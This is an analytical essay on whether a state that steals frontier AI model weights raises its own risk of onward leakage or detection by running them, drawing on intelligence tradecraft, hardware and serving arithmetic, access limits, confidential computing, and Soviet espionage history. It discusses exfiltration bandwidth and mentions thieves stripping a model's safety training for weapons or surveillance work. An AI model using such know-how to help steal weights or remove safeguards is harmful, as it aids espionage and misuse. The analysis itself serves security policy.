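# Exposure of stolen frontier model weights inside the thief state's networks

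## The question and the ideas it rests on

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which hold its abilities. A state that steals the weights of a leading model has a working copy of a system that may have cost its developer billions to make. To benefit from the copy, the state has to run it, which takes many specialised chips, people who know how to operate them, and connections to the offices that want the results. Another country's spies could get in through any of these. The question is whether using stolen weights makes a state more likely to lose them to someone else or to reveal that it has them.

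The original developer is the company the weights were stolen from. The thief state is the state whose services stole them and which now holds a copy. A rival service is any other state's intelligence service that tries to get into the thief state's networks. An onlooker is any outside party that could notice the theft, including the original developer's government. The models at issue are frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time.

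### What a thief gets

A language model runs as a very long series of multiplications and additions. A program turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights, layer after layer, to produce a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until those predictions are good. The program that does the arithmetic is short compared with the weights, and much of it follows published designs. An excellent model differs from a useless one of the same shape almost entirely in the values of its weights.

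Those values are stored in ordinary computer files, so a copy is identical to the original. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a disk from an electronics shop. After a theft, the original developer still has its own files and may not notice that they were copied, but it cannot control how the copy is used. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report on the security of AI companies, points out that whoever holds the weights can run the model without some of the developer's safety mechanisms and without any supervision by the developer.

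A stolen copy of the weights is as good as the original only if the thief has hardware to run the model and software that fits its design. The weights also come without the training data or the staff who know how to build the successor, so the copy matches the original on the day of the theft and then starts to become outdated.

People also use "stealing a model" to describe distillation, in which a company sends another model many questions, usually through the paid interface for programmers (the API), and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, recounts that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly tied to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. Moon (2026) reported in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* that in September 2026 US agencies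 publicly accused several Chinese companies of distillation. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, calls this "theft via distillation". The phrase is reasonable in ordinary speech, but the distiller never holds the original weights. It has a different model that imperfectly resembles the original, and a rival service that stole from it would get only that imitation.

Unauthorised use is also different from the theft of weights. Criminals obtain a company's login credentials for a model and run up its bill or resell the access, which Google's investigators call "LLMJacking". Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports the investigators' figures: fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and a total of $1 million at some organisations before someone cut off the access. The host can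 end this abuse by cancelling a credential because the weights never leave its machines, but no one can revoke a copy of the weights on another state's disks.

### Whether it has happened

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

The closest case since then is a pair of break-ins at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the firm's investigation of the first break-in, in early October 2026, found that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese report on the same disclosure, states that the material included incomplete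 model weights. Fireworks blames a criminal group, not a state, and nothing suggests that any leading developer's weights were involved. The case therefore shows that outsiders do reach weights on hosted machines, but it does not change the finding about frontier models. In early December the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relays the unfavorable results, which concern the risk of theft. No confirmed theft from a leading developer appears to have come to light by then.

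The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a successful theft would leave the same public record as no theft. The Fireworks episode also shows that such facts can surface slowly even when the victim is looking. As 林 notes, the firm's first notice in October reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, and the correction came a month later. Without a confirmed case, claims about what happens to weights after they are stolen have to rest on analogy with other stolen secrets and on reasoning about how such models run.

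### How spies collect from other spies

The closest analogy is the habit intelligence services have of stealing from one another's thefts. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu (2017), in *Walking in your enemy's shadow*, sorted collection into five kinds according to where the information comes from. Both were then researchers at the security company Kaspersky, and they offer the scheme as a working tool for outsiders, conceding that insiders may quarrel with the details. Seen from a capable service, Agency A, the kinds are these:

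- **First-party collection:** what Agency A gathers for itself, by tapping lines or breaking into machines.
- **Second-party collection:** what a partner service shares with it, wherever the partner got it.
- **Third-party collection:** what it obtains through organisations that carry or hold a great deal of data, such as telephone companies, social media platforms and advertising networks, with or without their knowledge.
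- **Fourth-party collection:** what it obtains by intercepting the hacking operation of another service, Agency B.
- **Fifth-party collection:** what falls to it when Agency B, whose operation it is already intercepting, turns out to be intercepting a further service, Agency C. This is mostly luck, and no service could plan a steady supply of it.

In fourth-party collection, one intelligence agency intercepts what another has stolen. Suppose Agency B has infected a foreign ministry's computers. Every night, B's malware sends the day's documents to a command server, a machine that B rents in a third country, and B's staff log in to fetch them. Agency A taps a cable leading to that server and copies the documents as they pass, so it can read the ministry's papers without breaking into the ministry's computers.

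It is also passive collection, because A only listens to data in transit, either between the victim and the server or between the server and B. Hackers often chain several servers together to hide their tracks, and each link gives A another place to intercept the data. Encryption protects B only if B keeps the keys safe, and Guerrero-Saade and Raiu expect a strong service to go after the keys before it tries to break the cipher. In active collection, A breaks into the command server and installs its own software. A learns more this way, since it can watch B's operators log in, but it also leaves traces. Passive collection leaves hardly any, so outsiders can barely observe it, and the publicly known cases are probably skewed towards active collection.

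The term "fourth-party collection" fits only part of this subject. During the theft, the weights may well pass through command servers, and a well-placed rival service could take them there by fourth-party collection in the strict sense. The hacking operation ends once the weights reach the thief state's own networks. A rival service that then breaks into that state's computers is doing first-party collection, or third-party collection if it gets in through a cloud company. The worry about *running* stolen weights concerns this later stage, so cases of spies tapping other spies' operations support it only indirectly. They show that services have the skill and desire to spy on each other, but they are weaker evidence about how well a state guards its own research computers.

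### Exposure, onward leakage and detection

Exposure is how many ways outsiders could reach or notice the stolen weights, and how easy those ways are. Onward leakage occurs when another party obtains a working copy from the thief state. Detection occurs when an observer concludes, on good evidence, that the weights were stolen and that a particular party holds them. The three are easy to confuse, but one can easily occur without another.

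Exposure, onward leakage and detection are separate things. Suppose the thief state installs the weights at four research institutes, one of which lets contractors log in from home. This raises exposure, but nothing leaks if no rival intelligence service ever tries the contractors' accounts. If one gets in and copies the files, believing that the institute built the model itself, there is onward leakage because a second state has a working copy, but nobody outside knows that a theft took place. If instead a manager at the institute boasts about the model's origin on an open telephone line while the original developer's government is listening, there is detection without onward leakage.

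Detection may also have nothing to do with how the thief handles the weights. The original developer might discover the break-in from its own logs the next morning and trace it to its source. This would not be evidence that running stolen weights is dangerous for the thief, because the developer would have traced the theft even if the thief had locked the files away and never run them.

### Softer than what?

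To call the thief state a "softer target" is to make a comparison, and people who use the phrase seldom say with what.

One can compare the thief state's networks with the same networks before the theft. The answer is then almost automatically yes, because the networks held no stolen weights before. But the theft has mainly made a break-in more valuable. Whether it has also made one easier depends on how the state stores the weights, and a state that understands their value may tighten its security.

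A rival service that only wants the model will compare the thief state with the original developer, which may not be especially well protected. The reviews that the *Financial Times* described put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of five security levels on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. According to ynet's summary, they can handle routine attacks but remain open to advanced espionage by well-resourced states. Brianna Rosen, a former senior official at the US National Security Council, told the newspaper that neither company fully meets even the third level. A thief state could be fairly careless by the standards of its own military and still be harder to steal from than either company.

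One can also compare the weights with the thief state's other secrets. A list of agents keeps its value in a safe that three people can open, but weights have to be loaded onto computers to be useful. They may therefore be the most reachable of the state's serious secrets, yet still be harder to reach there than at the company they came from. "Softer target" would then be true compared with the state's other secrets and false compared with the company, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

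### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the case that theft breeds exposure runs as follows.

1. To profit from stolen weights, the thief state must run them.
2. Running them on a useful scale spreads them over more machines, and brings more people and more networks into contact with them.
3. This spread adds ways in for outsiders.
4. Rival services are able to use those ways in, and will use them.
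5. What they reach, they can copy, or they can recognise it as the original developer's model.

It follows that by running the weights, the thief state raises both the chance that a second state obtains a working copy (leakage) and the chance that an onlooker learns of the theft (detection). These chances are higher than they were before the thief state began using the weights, but they are not necessarily large. Showing that the thief is easier to rob than the original developer would require a further premise about how well each of them guards its machines.

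Premise 1 is the firmest. Fine-tuning a model (training it further to adapt it to new work) involves running it, and so does distilling a smaller model from it. A thief could keep the files in reserve, or take them only to study the original model for weaknesses, though even that study requires running the model a little. The premise leaves open where the thief runs the model, and the most conspicuous option, selling access to the public, looks like a poor one. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he admits he wrote hastily, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and economies of scale. He makes an exception for a stolen model that the developer had not yet released and that offered the best performance for its price. If he is right, a thief will usually gain by using the model privately, for hacking, weapons work or research,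 and will have fewer outside customers to worry about than a commercial developer has.

Premise 2 is a matter of degree. A thief state could keep the weights on one cluster (many AI chips linked together to run or train large models) in a single guarded building, or on dozens of clusters across the country. The argument weakens as the number of clusters the thief needs gets smaller.

Premise 3 depends on more than the number of ways in. If there are *n* ways in, and each gives rivals an independent chance *p* of success in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented *p* of 1 per cent, that chance is just under 10 per cent for ten ways in and about 39 per cent for fifty. But the ways in are not independent. One administrator's password may open forty of the fifty, which makes the count misleading. A thief that adds guards as fast as it adds machines also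 lowers *p* as *n* rises.

Premise 4 combines a claim about ability with a claim about willingness, and the claim about willingness is less secure. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu stress that even the strongest agencies conserve their resources. Before pursuing a target, an agency checks whether its existing tools will work, whether it has credentials from another source, and whether an ally is already inside. If the answers are even slightly discouraging, it may give up on a desirable target. They make an exception for targets of truly critical value, and frontier weights would plausibly qualify for a state that has no comparable model. A state whose own companies build such models has little use for another copy, though it would very much like to know about the theft. The services best able to break in may therefore have the least reason to take the weights, which weakens the conclusion about leakage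 but does not affect the one about detection.

Premise 5 further separates the two conclusions. To copy the weights, a rival service must reach the files and move about two terabytes out of a hostile network without being stopped. Recognising the model may take much less, perhaps some of its outputs or an internal memo that names it. An observer could find such evidence in parts of the thief state's networks that have never held the weights.

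## How far stolen weights must spread before they are useful

A thief state's exposure depends on what it wants the model for. A few specialists could study it for weaknesses on a single rack of computers. A hacking or intelligence unit could run it as a private service for its own operators. A laboratory could fine-tune it and use it to speed up work on the state's own AI models. Or the government could use it across ministries, the armed forces and industry. The number of chips needed rises steeply from the first of these uses to the last. The number of sites and the number of people able to copy the files change less regularly, and the claim that using the model increases exposure depends on those two numbers.

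### The hardware for one copy

A large model runs at a useful speed only if all its weights are in the fast memory attached to the chips. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, which nearly fills the memory of 16 chips with 64 GB each. The model also needs working memory for every conversation in progress, to store intermediate results for all the text it has processed. Doubling the count to 32 chips is a reasonable allowance for this, but it is only an assumption.

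Developers of closed models keep the sizes of their models secret, so estimates have to rely on open-weight models, which anyone may download. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores most of them at about half a byte each, and the files total 1.56 TB. The American chip maker AMD (2026) ran the model on eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 GiB of memory each. The weights took up 191 GiB per chip, and AMD estimates that one conversation of a million tokens (word fragments) would add about 14 GiB. Older hardware requires more chips. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes the same model running on 32 Nvidia H100s with 80 GB each. Twenty H100s could hold the files, but the software has to divide the model into equal slices, and 32 was the only number of H100s that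 worked.

China, the thief state people usually have in mind, would probably use Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, the Ascend 910C has 128 GB of memory and the newer 950DT has 144 GB. Thirteen 910Cs could hold Kimi K3's weights, and 16 to 32 would leave enough memory to run the model. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs around $20,000, so sixteen would cost about $320,000, not including servers and cabling. Any serious intelligence service can afford that, and the hardware would fit in one room.

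### Serving many users

If each copy serves 100 people at once, 10,000 simultaneous users need 100 copies, or 3,200 chips at 32 chips per copy. The cases above give some support for 32 chips per copy, but 100 users per copy is a guess. That guess looks about right for a small installation, since AMD set up its eight chips to take at most 64 requests at a time, each of up to roughly 16,000 tokens, in a trial meant to test whether the model worked rather than how fast it could run.

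Large installations handle far more requests at once with the same amount of memory. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), a paper by Huawei's own engineers, reports a test with a DeepSeek model on 144 Ascend 910C chips. Each chip consists of two linked pieces of silicon with about 64 GB each, so the test used 288 pieces. Each piece handled 60 requests at once, for a total of 17,280, and each request received about 20 tokens a second. The guess of 100 users per 32 chips comes to about three users per 64 GB, or about a twentieth as many.

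Operators prefer to run these models on large installations because of how the models are built. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models are divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them (16 out of 896 in Kimi K3). All the experts must stay in memory, because nobody can tell in advance which ones the next token will need. On a small installation, expert weights that are mostly idle take up much of each chip's memory. If the operator spreads one model over hundreds of chips, each chip holds only one or two experts, thousands of users keep those experts busy, and most of the memory is free for conversations. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes DeepSeek running its models on 144 Nvidia chips at a time for the stage that writes the answer, and LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert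 Parallelism* (2025) describes running a trillion-parameter model on 128. The hosting company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more for Kimi K3.

Huawei's test somewhat overstated the hardware's performance. Every prompt and every answer was 2,000 tokens long, whereas inputs averaged 13,000 tokens in a production workload that the same engineers describe. One person can also create as much load as many users. A hacker may set twenty AI agents to work on twenty targets, which adds the load of twenty users. With these corrections, 10,000 people might need anything from a few hundred chips to several thousand.

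Even at the high figure of 3,200 chips, the weights can stay in one building. Huawei's standard large machine links 384 chips in 16 racks, so nine machines would supply enough. Its engineers ran 46,080 requests at once on one such machine, with other servers processing the prompts. One data centre can run all 100 copies in the arithmetic, or a few large installations that do the same work, so the number of copies is a misleading measure of how far the weights must spread.

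The weights spread to new sites mainly because organisations keep their networks separate. A navy that runs its secret systems on a network with no outside connection cannot use a model in a civilian data centre. It needs its own chips, administrators and copy of the weights, as does a weapons laboratory or a state oil company that refuses to send its documents elsewhere. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists five settings in which a developer has to protect its weights: training, research, internal use, a public interface, and "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organisation runs the model itself. A thief state can serve millions of users from one copy at a central site, but if it lets each ministry install the model, it may have thirty copies with a hundred users each.

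### From the spy service to the laboratory

An intelligence service can buy and maintain 32 chips itself, but research and wide use require many more, along with engineers who have run such systems before. Companies have most of both. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that companies owned about 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in 2025, up from less than 40 per cent in 2019, while governments and universities owned about 15 per cent. The estimate appears to treat every company as private, which would include Chinese state-owned firms, so Beijing can commandeer more capacity than the split suggests, though it would still rely on those firms' staff.

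China has plenty of hardware for this purpose. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates, with a wide margin of error, that Chinese users have access to computing power equivalent to 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, including about 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. The 3,200 chips in the example would be half of one per cent of those 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, so 3,200 would be less than a day's output. More than a third of ChinaTalk's total is in machines that Chinese users reach remotely, many of them in Southeast Asia. A thief would want to avoid those because the weights would then be stored abroad, but well over a million H100-equivalents would remain in China.

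The likely hosts are Huawei's cloud business, the other large technology companies and the public computing centres. Tom's Hardware's *China's GPU cloud consolidates around Baidu and Huawei* notes that Ascend chips supply a growing share of the AI computing at state-owned enterprises and government-backed clouds. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) describes a government-led expansion of such centres across the regions. These sites have the chips and the staff, but their operators built them to serve many customers and to connect to the outside world.

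A state with few chips has a harder choice. Russia could certainly run a model for a few hundred officers, but it might have to rent chips to serve more. Renting 32 H100s from Hyperstack costs $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year, which is cheap for a frontier model. But the weights would be on the machines of a foreign company that answers to a foreign government.

For anything beyond the first two uses, the spy service has to give the files to someone else, so its officers copy them to the laboratory's storage. Somebody senior there has to know enough to assign chips to the job, engineers have to get the model running, and the cluster's administrators have to keep it running. The administrators may never learn where the model came from, yet they control machines that hold the weights in memory. If the host sells AI models and the stolen one is better, it will be tempted to train its products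 on the stolen model's answers, whether or not the spy service agreed to that. From then on, the service no longer has sole control over how many people know about the model or how many other models are trained on its answers.

### What the files leave out

Putting stolen weights to use arguably does not take many people. RAND names only two things a thief needs besides the weights: chips to run them on, and the model's architecture, meaning the plan of its layers and connections, which an engineer might infer from the structure of the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), likewise describes a stolen weight file as a capability that can be used immediately, without further research. Hyperstack's experience is consistent with this, since with free public software, Kimi K3 was answering questions eleven minutes after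 launch.

But Moonshot wanted outsiders to succeed. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company published a technical report and three pieces of infrastructure software with the weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) says the software provides fast routines for the chips, a library that moves data between experts, and tools for running AI agents at scale. AMD worked through the 497,220 blocks of numbers in the files and applied rules for which parts to split between chips and which to repeat on every chip. A thief who has only the weights of a closed model has to reconstruct that guidance.

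Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's technical secrets too. The developer's software would save the thief a great deal of work, but not all of it, because the developer wrote it for its own chips. Hyperstack ran into a mild version of this problem with Kimi K3. The fastest routines for the model's compressed weights targeted Nvidia's newest generation, so on the older H100s the model had to use a substitute. Moving from Nvidia to Huawei is a much bigger step, and Epoch AI judges Huawei's software to be far less mature than Nvidia's.

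The Huawei paper credits more than 120 contributors, which gives an idea of the effort behind a first-rate service. A thief would need fewer people, because the system already serves several models and adapting it to one more is a smaller job. But keeping a model running takes continuing work. One installation can involve hundreds of processes on tens of servers, and a single failed chip may stall the rest. Huawei's engineers at first restarted the whole cluster after each failure and only later learned to repair parts of it separately. A spy service that wants a dependable tool for its operators will want engineers like these on call, though it can manage with a handful if it accepts slow answers and an occasional day's outage.

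Getting the most out of a model also requires software that lets it search files, write and test programs, and keep track of a long task. Commercial products include such tools, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count them among the know-how that does not come with the weights, along with the methods for training a model and improving it afterwards. A hacking unit would have to build its own tools or adapt free ones, such as those that Moonshot released. A programmer can do this without access to the weights, by sending the model questions and reading the answers.

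Training methods matter to a state that wants to build a successor to the stolen model. The stolen model helps, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is useful only to an organisation with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. The number of people involved grows fastest in this case because the state needs a full AI laboratory.

### Research multiplies the versions

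Fine-tuning a model usually takes more hardware than running it. The usual method adjusts every weight and needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer stores the size and direction of recent changes along with the weights. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 16 TB, or 250 chips with 64 GB each, not counting working memory. A less demanding method freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes little more hardware than running the model.

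Full fine-tuning produces a new file as large as the original, with nearly all its abilities. Engineers save such files repeatedly during the work in case something goes wrong, so a month of experiments can leave dozens on the laboratory's disks. The cheaper method produces small add-on files that are useless without the original model. Engineers will also want compressed versions that run on fewer chips. RAND observes that models work decently at four bits per weight, which would cut the trillion-parameter file to half a terabyte. If the engineers distil a smaller model from the stolen one, it will have part of the original's ability and almost any office could run it.

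A rival service does not need the original file if a model derived from it will do. Derived models are also likely to have looser protection, because people tend to guard the original more carefully than later experiments. RAND's description of a developer with ordinary good security allows for a similar problem, in which researchers may copy weights to another server to work on them and leave copies that nobody tracks.

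### Who can copy the model and who can only question it

Most users of an AI model never touch its weights. They exchange text with a model running on a machine they cannot log in to. Ten thousand analysts with permission to send queries could gossip about the model or lose their passwords, but none of them could copy the weights to a disk. A rival intelligence service that stole an analyst's password could use the model until someone noticed, and could distil an imitation from its outputs. To get the weights, it would still have to find a way from the query service into the machines behind it, which flaws in the software can provide.

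RAND's recommendations for developers suggest that few people need more than query access. At the third of its five security levels, RAND would let 20 people copy the weights, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 run their own programs on them through a channel that limits how much data comes out. A company could stay within those limits and still serve users worldwide. But the limits are targets, and real numbers may be higher because there are doubts about whether OpenAI and Anthropic fully reach that level.

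Research makes it harder to keep users away from the weights. An analyst needs only the model's answers, but a scientist studying how the model produces them needs access to the weights and intermediate results. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and studying a model's inner workings gives its users the full weights. A laboratory of 200 researchers can therefore have more people able to copy the model than a national service with a million users.

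The table gives rough figures for the four uses. These figures are judgements based on the arithmetic above and RAND's limits, not measurements, and a careless state could exceed all of them.

| Use | Sites | People able to copy the weights | People able to send queries | Running copies | Derived models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study by a small team | 1 | 5–20 | The same people | 1 | None, or a version without safety training |
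| Service for one unit | 1–2 | 10–40 | 50–1,000 | 1–5 | A few |
| Fine-tuning and AI research | 1–5 | 50–300 | Hundreds to a few thousand | 5–50 | Dozens, many of them full-sized |
| Wide use from a central site | 1–3 | 50–200 | 10,000 to millions | A few large installations, or 100 and more small ones | A few |
| Wide use with separate installations | 10–50 | Several hundred to thousands | 10,000 to millions | 10 to several hundred | Dozens |

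Wide use appears twice because exposure depends more on how the state organises it than on the number of users. Wide use run from a central site exposes the weights to no more people than a research programme does. The premise that use requires spread is therefore weak for a small team or a single unit, fairly strong for research, and strong for wide use only if the state lets other organisations hold the files. These are starting figures for a state that takes ordinary care. They do not cover how far it could reduce exposure with more effort, or how much usefulness it would lose by doing so.

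### Which motives need wide use

Of the reasons Banerjee lists for stealing a frontier model, only selling public access needs a very large number of users, and he considers it a poor reason. He also sees little value in stealing weights to learn how the developer made them, since they reveal little beyond the architecture. He makes an exception for a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because the thief could extract trade secrets by asking the model for them. A small team with one copy would be enough for either purpose.

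Another motive is to remove the model's safety training and use it for purposes the developer forbids. Banerjee mentions weapons development, bioterrorism and mass surveillance. A weapons programme has few users and strong reasons to keep the number small. Surveillance can also involve few people, but it can take an enormous amount of computing. If the model reads a whole population's messages, software queries it continuously and only a small office reads the results. Such a system might fill thousands of chips at one site, with fewer human users than a mid-sized company has.

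He sees more value in an unreleased model, provided that it speeds up AI research. His example is an internal model that makes research five times faster, which a lagging country could use to catch up. Of all the uses for stolen weights, AI research involves the most access to the weights and produces the most derived models. Researchers could get part of the benefit with only query access, by asking the model questions and having it write their code. But a laboratory in a race will also want to fine-tune the model, study its internals and use it to train a successor, and the people best placed to do this work at the companies that would receive the model from the spy service.

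A thief could also sell the weights to another government. Banerjee suggests a price of $100 million or more but doubts that many buyers would pay it. The thief would need to run the model for little more than a demonstration, but would be deliberately giving a second state a working copy.

His list does not include ordinary use across government and industry, and his doubts about the resale price suggest why. If open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, a stolen model adds little for everyday work. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 came close to the leading Western models of the time on popular benchmarks. A ministry that wants help drafting letters, or a factory that wants better scheduling, can install a model like that openly and let anyone use it. The state would need a stolen model for this work only if it were far ahead of any model it could download, and a model that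 far ahead would be worth more to the state's hackers, weapons designers and AI researchers, who are a much smaller group of users.

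## How closely a thief could hold the weights, and at what cost

A state stricter than the one those estimates assume could keep its only copy of the weights on one cluster in a guarded building. It might give twenty people access to the files and let everyone else only send questions to the model. If that works, thousands of officials could use the model without creating any new place to steal the weights from, and the premise that use spreads the weights would be wrong.

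The most secure arrangement is an air gap, in which the cluster has no outside connection. Users go to the building, or staff carry questions in and answers out. That may suit forty weapons scientists, but hackers who want answers in seconds need a line to the cluster. The operator can limit that line's bandwidth so much that sending out the weights, which are vastly larger than any answer, would take years.

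A narrow line protects a service for one unit far better than a national one, because the line must have enough capacity for all the users' text. At 20 tokens a second and roughly four bytes a token, a hundred continuous conversations produce about 0.7 GB of text a day. A line with just enough capacity for them would take eight years to carry out a two-terabyte file. The 17,280 simultaneous requests in Huawei's test would produce about 120 GB a day, and a line with capacity for those could carry out the same file in 17 days. The operator can also inspect the traffic, which makes smuggling harder whatever the line's capacity.

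### Hardware that hides the weights

An administrator of an ordinary cluster can read whatever is in its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The weights stay encrypted in storage, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected region that the rest of the machine cannot read. Before it receives the key, the chip sends a signed statement of the software it is running, so that altered software never receives the weights. A tamper-proof weight module would go further, using a purpose-built device to protect the weights even from someone who has physical possession of it.

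Confidential computing is already on the market, but it has not been enough to secure the weights at the companies that developed them. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, thought OpenAI and Anthropic were probably using Nvidia's version. He still put both at only the second of RAND's five security levels in late 2024, largely because around a thousand employees could interact with the weights in their daily research. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government what the field should do next. Putting confidential computing into practice ranked fourth in importance, and developing a tamper-proof module ranked eighth. In 2026, a thief can therefore get chips that support confidential computing but would have to invent the tamper-proof module.

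Confidential computing also poses a problem for a thief that it does not pose for the original developer. It depends on secret keys that the manufacturer builds into each chip, so a state that ran stolen weights on Nvidia hardware would be trusting an American company to keep them safe. The state would presumably prefer a domestic manufacturer if its protection were as good. No hardware can protect the weights from people who are allowed to release the key that decrypts them.

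### The price of secrecy

Restricting access to the weights hurts research most. Scientists can freely query a model whose weights are locked away, but they need the weights to study its inner workings or fine-tune it. If only twenty people may do such work, other scientists must wait for one of them to run their experiments.

The thief also gives up outside help. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, engineers at AMD and Hyperstack got it running on their own hardware and published how they did it. Nobody outside the building will do that for a stolen model, and the engineers inside cannot discuss their problems with colleagues elsewhere or publish their results. A company that lends its best people to the project gets nothing it can show to customers or recruits.

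A thief state would lose less than it seems by restricting the number of users. Defense One (2026) reports that the US threat assessment of March 2026 describes China as driving AI adoption at scale. A sealed model can contribute little to that, but open-weight models can do most everyday work. The armed forces may lose more, because they need practice using the model. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that they take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage, by which time a stolen model would be badly out of date. They could shorten the delay by practising on an open model and switching to the stolen one later.

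### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic project used stolen knowledge on an enormous scale, but hardly anyone was told that it was stolen. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), all the intelligence went to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the work. In a July 1943 memorandum, he analysed 237 reports from the United States. With special permission, he shared parts of the material with Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, and a couple of others. Tens of thousands of workers built the mines, reactors and factories. In early 1947 the design centre at Sarov became a closed, fenced zone, and mapmakers left it off every map. Government decrees called the bomb a "rocket engine", and officials wrote in words such as "uranium" by hand, apparently because they did not trust the typists.

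The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, followed an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, supplied in 1945. Most of the people who built the bomb learned where the design came from only in the 1990s.

Secrecy made the Soviet bomb designers' work harder. Those who did not know that the Americans had already tested the design had to justify each part for themselves. The few who did know ordered extensive checks, since Kurchatov feared that the material might be disinformation. Even so, according to several Russian accounts, the American design saved about a year.

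Compartmentalization could also be absurd. Shortly before the hydrogen bomb test of August 1953, a manager in the Sarov design department leaned on the bomb and marvelled at Soviet secrecy. He told his colleagues that the prime minister had just announced that the country had a hydrogen weapon, and that they had no idea who had made it.

Soviet intelligence officers waited more than forty years for public credit for the theft. After the Soviet Union collapsed, former officers claimed in print that they were the bomb's true creators. Khariton gave the scientists' side in 1992 and confirmed that the first Soviet bomb was a copy.

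Western governments had found out much earlier, without getting into Sarov. A chronology by the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, records that in 1945 Igor Gouzenko defected from Soviet service, and Elizabeth Bentley and Whittaker Chambers told the FBI about Soviet espionage in the United States. In the second half of 1946 Meredith Gardner, an American codebreaker working on intercepted Soviet cables in a programme called Venona, translated a message about the atomic bomb.

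Codebreakers could read only cables from 1945 and earlier, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information. Those cables still led investigators to Fuchs and several other atomic spies between 1948 and 1951. Fuchs was arrested in February 1950 after interviews with MI5, the British security service, according to *What's the Context?* (2020) on the British government's history blog. By then the Soviet Union had had the bomb for just over five months. The decrypts about atomic espionage became public only in July 1995, according to Benson, who wrote about them for the NSA.

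One leak did come from people working inside the project. The Soviet authorities had recruited German scientists, and American and British intelligence stumbled on a way to intercept the scientists' letters, according to *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an article published by the CIA. The letters helped show where the scientists were and what they were doing. Bringing in outside experts can therefore expose a project, though knowing where a laboratory is does not reveal that its designs are stolen.

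### Line X and the Farewell documents

The KGB's later programme to collect Western technology had many more customers. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss 1996) recounts that a few American officials suspected the programme existed throughout the 1970s but had no documents to prove it until 1981. Gus Weiss, an economist who worked on technology policy at the White House, was one of those officials.

The Soviet leadership had reorganised this collection in 1970 under a new KGB department, Directorate T, whose officers abroad were known as Line X. A state committee for science and a commission for the arms industry told them what to get. Military intelligence, the Academy of Sciences and the East European services also took part. By Weiss's account, Line X met between two-thirds and three-quarters of the requests and obtained thousands of documents and product samples, on subjects from radar to semiconductors.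 He concluded that the Soviet military and civilian sectors were largely basing their research on the West's.

Activity on this scale attracted notice. About a third of one 100-person Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to a Boeing plant put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Under President Carter, the CIA began reporting that Western computers were ending up in the Soviet defence industry. But when Weiss and his colleagues argued that there was a master plan, intelligence officials told them that they had no evidence or sources.

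Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, a 53-year-old engineer, supplied the evidence. His job in Directorate T was to evaluate what Line X brought in, so he saw material from the whole programme. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) traces his link with France to Prévost, a contact in the DST, the French counter-espionage service, who had once helped him hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris. According to Weiss, Vetrov volunteered out of conviction. In 1981 and 1982 he gave the French, who called him "Farewell", about 4,000 documents. They named more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB stations in the West and contained over 100 leads to the people those officers had recruited. They also described the programme's goals and the requests it had not yet met.

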